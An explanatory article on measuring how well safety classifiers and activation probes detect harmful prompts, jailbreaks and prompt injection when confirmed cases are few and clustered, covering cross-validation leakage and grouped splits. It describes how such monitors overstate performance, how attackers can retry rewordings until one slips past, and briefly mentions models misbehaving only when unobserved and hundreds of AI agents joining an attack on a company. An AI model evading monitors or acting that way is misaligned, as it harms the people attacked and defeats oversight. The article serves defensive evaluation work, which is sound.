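# Cross-validation and held-out evaluation when labelled harmful examples are few and clustered

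## What the evaluation must establish, and the data it has

Companies that run large language models often use a second, smaller system, called a classifier, to detect dangerous behaviour, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or an AI agent obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The classifier labels a prompt, an output or a transcript (the record of one run of an agent) as harmful or benign. Before anyone relies on it, the developer needs to know how much of the dangerous behaviour it will catch and how often it will raise a false alarm. Developers usually estimate these rates with a held-out test or cross-validation, both of which score the classifier on labelled examples kept out of its training. These methods work well when labelled examples are plentiful and unrelated to one another, but developers often have only a few dozen confirmed cases of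 dangerous AI behaviour, and many of those are variants of each other.

### From scores to flags

Most of these classifiers compute a score, then use it to make a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while processing its input, so running the probe takes little extra compute. The probe reduces the activations to one score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the prompt is flagged, and the developer can block it or pass it to a more expensive check. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some harmful prompts that a lower threshold would catch, so a classifier's success rate depends on the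 threshold.

Four counts describe the results at a given threshold. The counts below come from a dataset invented for illustration, with 60 harmful and 20,000 benign transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Benign | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags: 45 out of 60, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags: 200 out of 20,000, or 1%. Accuracy, the share of all examples that it gets right, is 98.9%, but a classifier that never flags anything would score 99.7%, so high accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can detect harmful examples. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* makes the same point about real data.

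Only 3.7% of the examples in that 2026 comparison of five safety classifiers are harmful, so the comparison ranks the classifiers by metrics computed on the harmful class.

A third measure, AUC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. The constructed dataset has 60 × 20,000 = 1.2 million pairs of one harmful and one benign example, and AUC is the share of them that the classifier ranks correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

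AUC is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it can be badly misleading about how one will perform in use. Suppose every harmful transcript scores above 95% of the benign ones and below the remaining 5%. The AUC is then 0.95, but recall is zero at any threshold that flags 1% of benign transcripts, because every harmful transcript scores below that threshold.

In an experiment by Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one detector reached an AUC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker plants text in a tool's result to take over an agent. With the threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%, the detector caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. These two results aren't directly comparable, because Gao computed the AUC over single attempts and the catches over cases, each attempted ten times. The threshold was also stricter than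 intended, since it flagged no benign attempts either. Still, a developer who had seen only the AUC would not have expected the detector to miss every case. On a different task, recognising high-stakes prompts, a detector with an AUC of 0.957 caught 64% of them with the threshold set for the same 5% limit.

The false-positive rate has to be low because harm is rare. If a service handles a million transcripts a day and ten of them are harmful, a classifier with the rates in the table would catch seven or eight of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would raise about 50,000. The number of alarms that reviewers can read or users will tolerate therefore determines the false-positive rate, and the evaluation must then measure recall at that rate. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they likewise give the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic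 ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

### Held-out tests and K-fold cross-validation

In a held-out test, the developer randomly splits the labelled examples, perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. The developer trains the classifier on the first part, freezes it and its threshold, and then scores the examples in the second part. If the developer also has to choose which version to keep or where to set the threshold, those choices require a third part. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, call this third part validation data and reserve the test data for the finished procedure.

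The result of a single split depends heavily on which examples land in the test part. A fifth of the constructed dataset contains about 12 harmful transcripts, so each one changes recall by more than eight percentage points. Baygin and colleagues give a smaller example, a test part of 18 with three expected positives. By chance, it may contain only one. The classifier can then get 17 of the 18 right, an accuracy of 94%, while the developer learns almost nothing about recall.

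K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the same examples by testing on each one once. The example below uses K = 5 and the constructed dataset.

1. Deal the transcripts at random into five folds, each with 12 harmful and 4,000 benign ones.
2. Put the first fold aside. Train a classifier on the other four, which hold 48 harmful and 16,000 benign transcripts, and score the first fold with it.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, training from scratch every time.
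4. Every transcript now has one score, from a classifier that did not train on it. Compute recall and the false-positive rate from these scores, either fold by fold and then averaged or all together.
5. Train the classifier for actual use on all 20,060 transcripts.

All 60 harmful transcripts now contribute to the estimate of recall, where the single split used 12. The estimate now describes the training procedure rather than one particular classifier. The five classifiers that produced the scores are discarded, and the sixth, which is made by the same procedure and put into service, is not itself tested. Because each of the five learned from only 80% of the data, the estimate may be slightly too low, which errs on the side of caution. Violations of the method's assumptions mostly make the estimate too high.

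### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that the test examples were drawn independently from the population the classifier will face. The second is that none of them were used to develop the classifier.

The choice of population matters even for benign examples, which are plentiful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, and a developer who tests on one stream of traffic and deploys on another may get two or three times as many alarms as expected.

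Independent examples are harder to get. If a classifier catches one wording of an attack, it will probably catch another that differs by a few words, so testing the second adds little information. Other fields met this problem earlier. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, that dataset has 30 independent units, however finely one cuts the recordings. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to drone radio signals. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation is sound when the examples are independent and interchangeable, but if part of a recording is in the training set and the rest is in the test set, the score measures how well the classifier fits that recording.

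A random split is still useful for some purposes. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones move, treats cross-validation as an estimate for one stated way of dividing the data. A random split can estimate how well a model predicts new moments in a known flight, but not how well it predicts a new flight. Similarly, a safety team could make some use of a random split if it expected only further copies of attacks already on file. Most teams want to know about new attacks, and for that purpose random folds give a score that is too high, sometimes by a wide margin.

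Breaches of the second assumption are called leakage, which occurs whenever information about the test examples reaches training or the choice of settings. The simplest form is overlap between the training and test sets. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set, for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, also appeared in the official training set. The overlap did little harm in this case, though that could be known only by checking. The best detector's AUC was 0.943 on the 762 new requests and 0.935 on the full set.

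Test data can also leak into development without leaving duplicates. A developer may adjust the threshold after seeing the test score, or stop training when that score peaks. Baygin and colleagues count any data used in this way as development data, whatever it is called. Preventing such leakage does not guarantee that the examples are independent. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), following a classification by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists overlap and non-independent examples as separate failures, and notes that the second can spoil an evaluation even when training and test data are strictly separated.

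### Why confirmed cases are few, and why they resemble each other

Harmful examples are scarce partly because developers train their models not to produce them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) also want to prepare for the possibility that a model with aims of its own might misbehave only rarely, or only when it expects not to be caught. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with 1,750 negatives in a spam task and 340 in an honesty task. This scarcity was artificial. Because spam is plentiful, they could still test on a set that was half spam, whereas a developer with 60 real cases has to draw both training and test examples from those 60.

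Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. Something that happens once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000, but will appear around a thousand times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look safe in a beta test and still give out dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. The developer needs the classifier before that happens.

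Suspicious transcripts also have to be confirmed, and telling attacks from benign requests takes expertise and therefore money. At Google DeepMind, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled both the short attack prompts and the benign prompts that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach worked. For some behaviours, even experts may not be enough. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there is still a lack of examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest.

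Confirmed cases tend to come in clusters, which are sets of examples with a common origin. A single incident can produce a cluster by leaving many records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts from one incident, in which some 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents joined the same attack on an outside company. A team that labelled every transcript of the attack as harmful would have hundreds of examples, all from the same event.

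Testing produces clusters too. To build one of their test sets, Kramár and colleagues applied a list of jailbreaks (standard ways of rewriting a prompt to get it past a model's safeguards) to every harmful prompt in another test set, producing many wordings of each attack. They shared no prompts between training and test, so the rewordings of one attack do not appear in both, but they still form a cluster within the test set. Repeated sampling has the same effect. Gao ran every AgentDojo case ten times, and 602 attempts from 82 cases reached scoring. In a second experiment, the monitor took a reading before each action by an agent working in a web browser, so 173 runs produced 2,237 rows of data.

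Preparing the training data can create clusters. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety classifier that answers questions about a piece of content. Its training recipe turns each harmful item into several examples by varying the question, and can then copy each example several times with new paraphrases of the question and instructions. This is reasonable for training, but splitting the data at random afterwards puts the same harmful item in both the training and held-out sets.

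### The constructed dataset

The 60 harmful transcripts in the table of counts have the same kind of structure. They fall into 12 clusters, labelled A to L:

| Cluster | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cluster A is one incident, logged 20 times. Cluster B is one attack template in 12 wordings. Cluster C is one task that testers sampled repeatedly, and the agent misbehaved in eight of the samples. Clusters D to H are smaller groups of the same sorts, and I to L are single cases not known to be related to any others. The 20,000 benign transcripts are a random sample of ordinary traffic. Nobody has read them all, so most are only presumed benign. The dataset is invented and deliberately uneven. Cluster A supplies a third of the harmful transcripts,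 clusters A to C supply two thirds, and the six smallest clusters together supply eight transcripts.

The recall of 75% could arise in quite different ways. The classifier might have caught all 45 transcripts in clusters A, B, C and D and missed every transcript in the other eight clusters. Or it might have missed only the 15 transcripts in clusters B and F and caught every transcript in the other ten. The table of counts is the same in both cases, although the classifier recognises four of the twelve kinds of attack in the first case and ten in the second.

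## How ordinary K-fold cross-validation overstates performance

Random folds split each cluster between the training and test sets. Cluster A holds 20 transcripts of one incident, so about four fall into each of the five folds, and the classifier that scores those four has trained on the other 16. It may flag them just by recognising a file name or web address that all 20 share. The resulting recall is too high as an estimate for new incidents.

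How much K-fold cross-validation overstates performance depends on how often a test example shares a cluster with a training example, and on how much that helps the model predict the test example's label.

### How often a test example has a sibling in training

Suppose a harmful example belongs to a cluster of size m, and each example goes into one of the K folds independently at random.

1. The example lands in some fold. The classifier that scores it trains on the other K − 1 folds.
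2. Each of its m − 1 siblings lands in the same fold with probability 1/K.
3. The classifier trains on no sibling only if all m − 1 of them land there, which has probability (1/K)^(m−1).
4. The probability of at least one sibling in training is therefore 1 − (1/K)^(m−1).

With five folds, this gives the following for the constructed dataset.

| Clusters | Size of each | Harmful transcripts | Probability of a sibling in training | Expected number with a sibling in training |
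|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20, 12, 8 | 40 | above 0.9999 | 40.00 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.998 | 4.99 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0.992 | 3.97 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| G, H | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| I, J, K, L | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 60 | | 55.04 |

On average, 55 of the 60 harmful transcripts (92%) are scored by a classifier trained on at least one sibling. If each fold contains exactly 12 harmful transcripts, the figure is slightly higher but still rounds to 92%.

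Suppose a different classifier from the one in the table of counts has a recall of 0.95 on transcripts with a sibling in training and 0.50 on transcripts without one. Five-fold cross-validation will report a recall of about 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.91. The first transcript of a new incident never has a sibling in training, so recall on new incidents is 0.50, and the classifier will miss one attack in two when the developer expects it to miss one in eleven.

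Changing the number of folds barely helps. The share of transcripts with a sibling in training is 87% with two folds and 93% with ten. A single random split with 20% for testing gives 92% again, because each sibling of a test example still has a one-in-five chance of being in the test set too. Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds doesn't help either. The repeats will give similar scores, around 0.91, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

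Some real collections leave even fewer examples without a sibling. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares safety judges, which decide whether a model's answer is harmful, on 16 models' answers to the same questions. A question can appear 16 times, or more when the attack technique also varies. With 16 answers per question, random five-fold splitting would leave an answer without a sibling in training about three times in 100 billion, so the study kept all answers to a question together. In one jailbreak collection that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined, all the prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end, so grouping by request would put the whole collection in a single cluster.

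*Refnd* (2026) measured this leakage in a biology task, predicting how strongly short protein fragments act against microbes. After a random split, 1,494 of the 1,725 test fragments (87%) had close relatives in the training set. The leakage also affected the comparison between two models. The more flexible model's correlation with the true values was 0.065 higher than the other's under the random split, but only 0.022 higher when the study kept relatives of the test fragments out of the training set. Random splits favour whichever model is better at memorising, so they can lead a developer to choose the wrong one.

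The recalls of 0.95 and 0.50 are invented, but *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured a mixture of the same kind. It tested models that assign purchases to categories from short descriptions, many of which recur. Under a random split, one model classified 43.8% of purchases correctly. Its accuracy was 54.0% on purchases whose descriptions had appeared in training and 29.6% on the rest. When identical descriptions were kept on the same side of the split, its accuracy was 40.4%. The random split overstated accuracy by 3.4 points, far less than the 24.4-point difference between familiar and new descriptions.

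Part of the reason is that grouping identical descriptions still leaves near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Descriptions that never recur may also be unusual and harder to classify. The constructed dataset has the same problem. About five of its transcripts are scored with no sibling in the training set, and four of those are the single cases I to L, which may be easier or harder than a typical new incident. A developer therefore can't measure recall on new incidents using only the few test examples that happened to have no sibling in training.

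### When a sibling helps

Having a test example's sibling in the training set helps a classifier only if it can recognise what the two have in common. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* analyses this effect in radio recordings cut into short segments. It defines optimism as the error rate on new recordings minus the error rate the evaluation reports. All segments of a recording have the same label, so a classifier that has trained on some of them can infer the label of another if it can tell which recording that segment came from. Its reported error is then close to zero, and the optimism is about as large as the error rate on new recordings. The overstatement is therefore greatest when the task is hard and the clusters are easy to tell apart.

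The study tests this on artificial data with two classes, eight recordings per class and 50 segments per recording. Each segment has 20 features. One feature weakly separates the classes, so the best possible rule gets about 65% of new segments right. The other 19 carry no information about the class, but each recording has its own random offset on them, much as each flight has its own background noise. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Guessing gets 0.5.

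| Typical size of the offset | Random folds | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 |

With no offset, the segments are still grouped into recordings, but the features don't reveal which recording a segment came from, and the two scores nearly agree. With a large offset, the classifier scores perfectly under random folds but does no better than guessing on new recordings. This gap of 0.5 is wider than the 0.35 between a perfect score and the best possible rule's score, because the offset also makes the classifier itself worse. With only 16 recordings to learn from, the forest relies on the offsets and misses the one feature that would have carried over to new recordings.

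The number of recordings that a linear classifier can memorise follows from a theorem that Cover published in 1965. Take N points in p dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and give each point one of two labels. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels is

C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × [the sum of (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to p − 1].

A linear classifier can separate N randomly labelled recordings by their offsets in p features with probability 1 when N is no larger than p, and with probability one half when N = 2p. In the simulation p is 19, so a linear classifier can separate up to 19 recordings by their offsets alone, whatever their labels. The random forest isn't linear and could separate more. With 64 recordings, it still scored 0.972 on random folds, but only 0.543 when whole recordings were held out.

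A probe may have thousands of features, which is easily enough to memorise the only 12 harmful clusters in the constructed dataset. This is true even though the theorem doesn't carry over exactly, because the 20,000 benign transcripts don't come from a handful of recordings.

The study also used real recordings of two drone models, four of each. The task was to tell the models apart, scored by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive). Averaged over the two drone models, F1 fell from 0.74 with random folds to 0.46 with whole recordings held out, about what guessing would give. A second analysis in the study gave a held-out F1 of 0.52, also close to guessing.

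On another task, detecting whether any drone was present, AUC fell only slightly, from 0.985 to 0.978. But the dataset has only one recording without a drone, so its segments had to appear in both training and test. Keeping the positive clusters whole doesn't remove the leakage if all the negatives come from one source.

### Two authors of most of the hateful posts

Researchers who build hate-speech detectors had already encountered this problem. By 2018, two published systems had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%, the first on a widely used collection of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 tweets from that collection, along with their authors. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and one of them had written more than 90% of the racist ones. The researchers calculated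 that a rule that recognised only these two users would reach an F1 of 87% without learning anything about hate speech.

The researchers reproduced both systems and first corrected a fault in each. One system had learned its word features from the whole collection, including the test tweets. The other had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. These corrections lowered the average F1 from 93% to 73% for the first system and from 94% to 80% for the second. When the researchers then kept each user's tweets on one side of the split, the average F1 fell to 44% and 35%, and the systems detected 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

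The last drop reflects more than the systems' reliance on recognising authors. So few people had written the hateful tweets that the researchers had to allocate the most prolific users deliberately, which they did in three different ways. Moving such a user out of the training set removes a large part of the hateful examples as well as the clues to that user's identity. The researchers also scored this test on two classes rather than three. Still, a recall of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with a system that had appeared to solve the problem.

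The arithmetic for random folds also applies to the tripled tweets. With 15% of the data in the test part, Arango and colleagues calculate that a tripled tweet has a 38% chance of appearing on both sides. That figure understates the leakage because it covers all the hateful tweets, most of which have no copy in the test part. For a copy that is in the test part, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.15², or 98%.

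The researchers also tried to improve the data by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets by other people from a second collection. The new training set had 7,006 tweets, less than half as many as before, but having more authors mattered more than having fewer tweets. On a third collection, the two systems' F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%.

### Eighteen datasets of prompts

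*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures this overstatement for classifiers that protect language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are harmful. These include direct requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of an agent's tools. The main classifiers are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations at the end of the user's message.

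For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation, which trains on all datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Two of the 18 datasets use the same password-protection instructions, so Fomin counted them as one, leaving 17 to hold out.

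Six of the datasets come with an official test split, and the AUC on those splits was 0.997. An official test split usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it gives a classifier that recognises the source the same advantage as random folds do. The next table compares accuracy on each official split with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Difference in points |
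|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the four large differences are too big to dismiss for that reason.

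Probes on three other models also scored above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation. With whole datasets held out, their AUCs were 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin puts the overstatement at between 8.0 and 16.5 points across the four models, although the rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by slightly more. Ordinary cross-validation also wrongly ranked the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B just ahead of the one on Llama, 0.998 to 0.996, when it was eight points behind on unseen datasets. Even the held-out scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin used accuracy in the same leave-one-dataset-out test to choose which layer of each model to probe.

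Despite its AUC of 0.912, the Llama probe detected only about 20% of jailbreaks and about 20% of instructions hidden in outside data when the threshold was set to flag 0.4% of prompts from the benign datasets. Detection also varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks through an agent's tools, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of InjecAgent.

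#### Datasets with only one label

The benchmark's composition could explain some of this. Six of the 17 datasets contain only harmful prompts, and five contain only benign ones, so in those eleven the source determines the label. Enron, for example, is a collection of ordinary company emails, so a probe that detects their format can label the prompts benign regardless of their content. This shortcut raises scores under random folds because every test prompt comes from a dataset that the probe has trained on. The gap might be much smaller for a team whose harmful and benign examples came from the same source.

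To check, Fomin repeated the comparison with only the mixed datasets, which contain both harmful and benign prompts. Without one that was 95% harmful, the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 across the other five, so single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation. The check is limited, though, because one of those five, WildJailbreak, is 91% harmful, although it supplies fewer than a tenth of their prompts. A mixed dataset may also take its harmful and benign prompts from different sources, each with a recognisable format.

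The constructed dataset could have the same flaw. Testers produced cluster C, while all the benign transcripts come from ordinary traffic. A classifier could label cluster C correctly by learning to recognize the test environment.

#### Recognising the source, and trying to prevent it

Fomin also trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy reached 96.6% using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much longer list of more interpretable features. The datasets were thus as easy to recognise as the recordings in the radio study.

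The safety probe may not use this information, even though it is available. In a version of the probe built on the sparse features, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features looked like shortcuts, because their weights fell by at least half or changed sign when at least one of the datasets was left out of training. Removing these 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

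Seven attempts to make the probes generalise better had little effect on the leave-one-dataset-out score.

| Change to the probe or its training | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples inversely to the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
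| Weight them inversely to the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, but removing the ones that identify the dataset raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Fomin infers that the directions that identify the source partly overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing the first damages the second. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, and a better method may exist, but for now a team can't assume that a standard correction during training has made its random folds trustworthy.

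Holding out one dataset can still leave very similar data in training. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests and resemble each other closely. The probe classified 71% of their prompts correctly when only one of the two was held out of training, and 45% when both were. Fomin also found exact duplicates across the benign datasets, which would inflate the leave-one-dataset-out score.

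### One harmful dataset against one benign dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report a much steeper fall. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one benign dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on a random 20% held out from the same two datasets. On datasets absent from training, across seven models and two choices of harmful training set, the probes caught between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of Dolly, a benign dataset. The probes therefore labelled most examples in all three datasets as benign.

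A simple model was enough to get high scores on the random split. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, reached between 84% and 100% on the same kind of split, and usually more than 95%.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts while keeping their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts benign. When the researchers had the same prompts reworded to remove the characteristic phrasing of the harmful datasets, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them benign. On a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-positive rate was between 40% and 80%.

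This is good evidence that the probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about how much clustering inflates a K-fold score. Each probe was trained on only one harmful source and one benign source, so label and source coincided completely, and there was no mixed-class check. The unseen datasets also differ from the training data in topic and writing style. A fall in accuracy could come from the loss of siblings, from these broader differences, or from both.

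Training on a single harmful source probably accounts for part of the collapse. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues report a recall of 7.5% or 29% on HarmBench and 15% or 42% on AdvBench, depending on the harmful training set. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on all the other datasets, had a recall of 43% on HarmBench and 91% on AdvBench. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

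The threshold may also account for some of the drop on new datasets. If all the scores on a new dataset are lower, recall at a fixed threshold can fall sharply even though harmful prompts still score above benign ones. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, and each of their unseen datasets contains only one label, so it is impossible to tell from their figures whether the scores shifted or the classifier failed to rank harmful prompts above benign ones.

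Keeping the dataset fixed and changing only the split, as the radio study did, better isolates the effect of clustering. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) did this for hate speech. It grouped posts by their representations inside a trained model and put each group entirely in either the training or the test set. With one way of allocating the groups, performance dropped drastically compared with a random split. These splits are designed to expose weaknesses, so the drop is probably larger than a typical new cluster would cause, but it shows that a classifier can fail badly on unfamiliar groups within the same dataset.

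A safety team will often face both effects at once, because a new incident is a new cluster and may also involve a kind of attack unlike any in the earlier clusters. Grouped cross-validation keeps every cluster whole on one side of each split, so the model gets no help from training on examples in the same cluster as the test examples. It reproduces the shift to new kinds of attack only if the existing clusters differ from one another as much as they will differ from future attacks.

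### When the gap is small

Holding out whole groups doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The study held out each of four attack families in turn, and average recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, with no false positives. Attacks with such a narrow goal may simply be alike. But the benign prompts in training and test came from one pool, so the detector could also have learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else. Holding out attack families can't distinguish between these explanations.

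*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) also found nearly perfect scores on some types of jailbreak that were absent from training. Three of those types belonged to a larger group, privilege escalation, whose other members were still in the training set. The study attributes the high scores to the similar prompts that remained in training.

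## Deciding what counts as one independent example

Grouped cross-validation removes leakage between related examples only if the developer groups the right ones. The 20 transcripts in cluster A record a single incident, so they clearly belong together. It is harder to decide whether to group two incidents that used the same attack template, or runs of one task on four different models. The right grouping depends on what will be new to the classifier when it is in use.

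### What will be new in use

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) sets out this choice for medical classifiers that use phone and wearable-sensor data. If a classifier will diagnose new patients, its developers should test it on people absent from the training data. If it will monitor a known patient, they should test it on later records from that person. If it will be used at another hospital, they should hold out all of one hospital's data. A classifier of dangerous AI behaviour can face all three situations, as well as attackers who adapt to it.

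| What is new in use | Division of the data that estimates performance | Example from the constructed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| An example from a known cluster | Train on the earlier examples in each cluster and test on the later ones | A 21st transcript of the incident in cluster A |
| A cluster from the same population | Hold out whole clusters | A 13th cluster, found in the same way as the other 12 |
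| A population | Hold out everything from one source | Attacks by real users, when testers produced the training examples |
| An attack adapted to this classifier | None | A rewording of template B that an attacker kept changing until it got through |

Random folds are often good enough for estimating performance on known clusters, although they let the classifier train on later variants of an attack and then be tested on earlier ones, which can't happen in use. For new clusters, a random split produces a test set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar examples, as the previous section showed. Keevers (2019) points out in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* that the resulting score also depends on how someone happened to collect the data.

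Holding out whole clusters estimates performance on new clusters only if the existing clusters are representative of them. Medical researchers can try to recruit patients at random, but a safety team has only the incidents that somebody noticed. If an earlier monitor found most of those incidents, the dataset will contain few attacks of the kind that monitor misses, however the examples are grouped.

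Testing a change of population is even harder, because each source counts as one unit. Fomin had 17 datasets to hold out, but a team whose harmful examples come only from testers and real users can run just two such tests. Baygin and colleagues warn that estimates from a few medical centres are very uncertain for the same reason. The population can also change while the classifier stays in the same setting. Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza from web searches, was accurate for several years and then got the timing and size of outbreaks wrong. Keevers suspects that changes in the search engine and in people's behaviour caused the errors.

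#### Attackers who adapt

Splitting existing data can't estimate how well a classifier will perform against attackers who adapt to it, because nobody wrote the existing examples in response to that classifier. Holding out a cluster keeps it out of training, but doesn't show what the cluster's author would have written after being blocked.

Keevers describes a similar problem in finance. An analyst can test a trading strategy on held-out past prices, and the result will still be wrong, because buying and selling the shares would have moved the price. He also points to image classifiers that score as well as humans in cross-validation but fail when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to an image.

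Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can gain a lot by trying repeatedly. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attempts on held-out clusters, and an attacker tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who uses each refusal to improve the next attempt will usually need fewer attempts. To measure this risk, a developer has to let people or automated systems attack the finished classifier. If the dataset includes attacks that people adapted to an earlier version, holding those out gives some idea of how attackers respond, but those people were responding to a different classifier.

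### Finding the clusters

Once the developer knows what will be new, they can work out which examples are related. The procedure below combines records of where the examples came from with a search for similar text.

1. Record the origin of every example: the incident, the task, the seed prompt from which someone rewrote it, the attack template, the author, the model and its version, and the pipeline that generated it. A synthetic variant takes the origin of the real example behind it.
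2. Decide which kinds of shared origin make two examples siblings, and link every pair that shares one.
3. Compare the texts, and link every pair whose similarity is above a threshold.
4. Merge linked examples into connected components. Two examples belong to the same component if a chain of links joins them, even when they have no direct link.
5. Read the pairs just above and just below the threshold, correct the links by hand, and merge again.

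The second step takes judgement, because linking on every field would join almost everything. If all 60 harmful transcripts came from two versions of one model, linking by version would leave at most two clusters. Whether to link by author depends on whose work the classifier will have to handle. Suppose one tester produced clusters C, D and E. They can stay separate if the classifier only has to handle more work by the same testers. If it has to handle work by new people, the three should become one cluster of 17, because the tester's habits of phrasing are a clue that won't be available in use.

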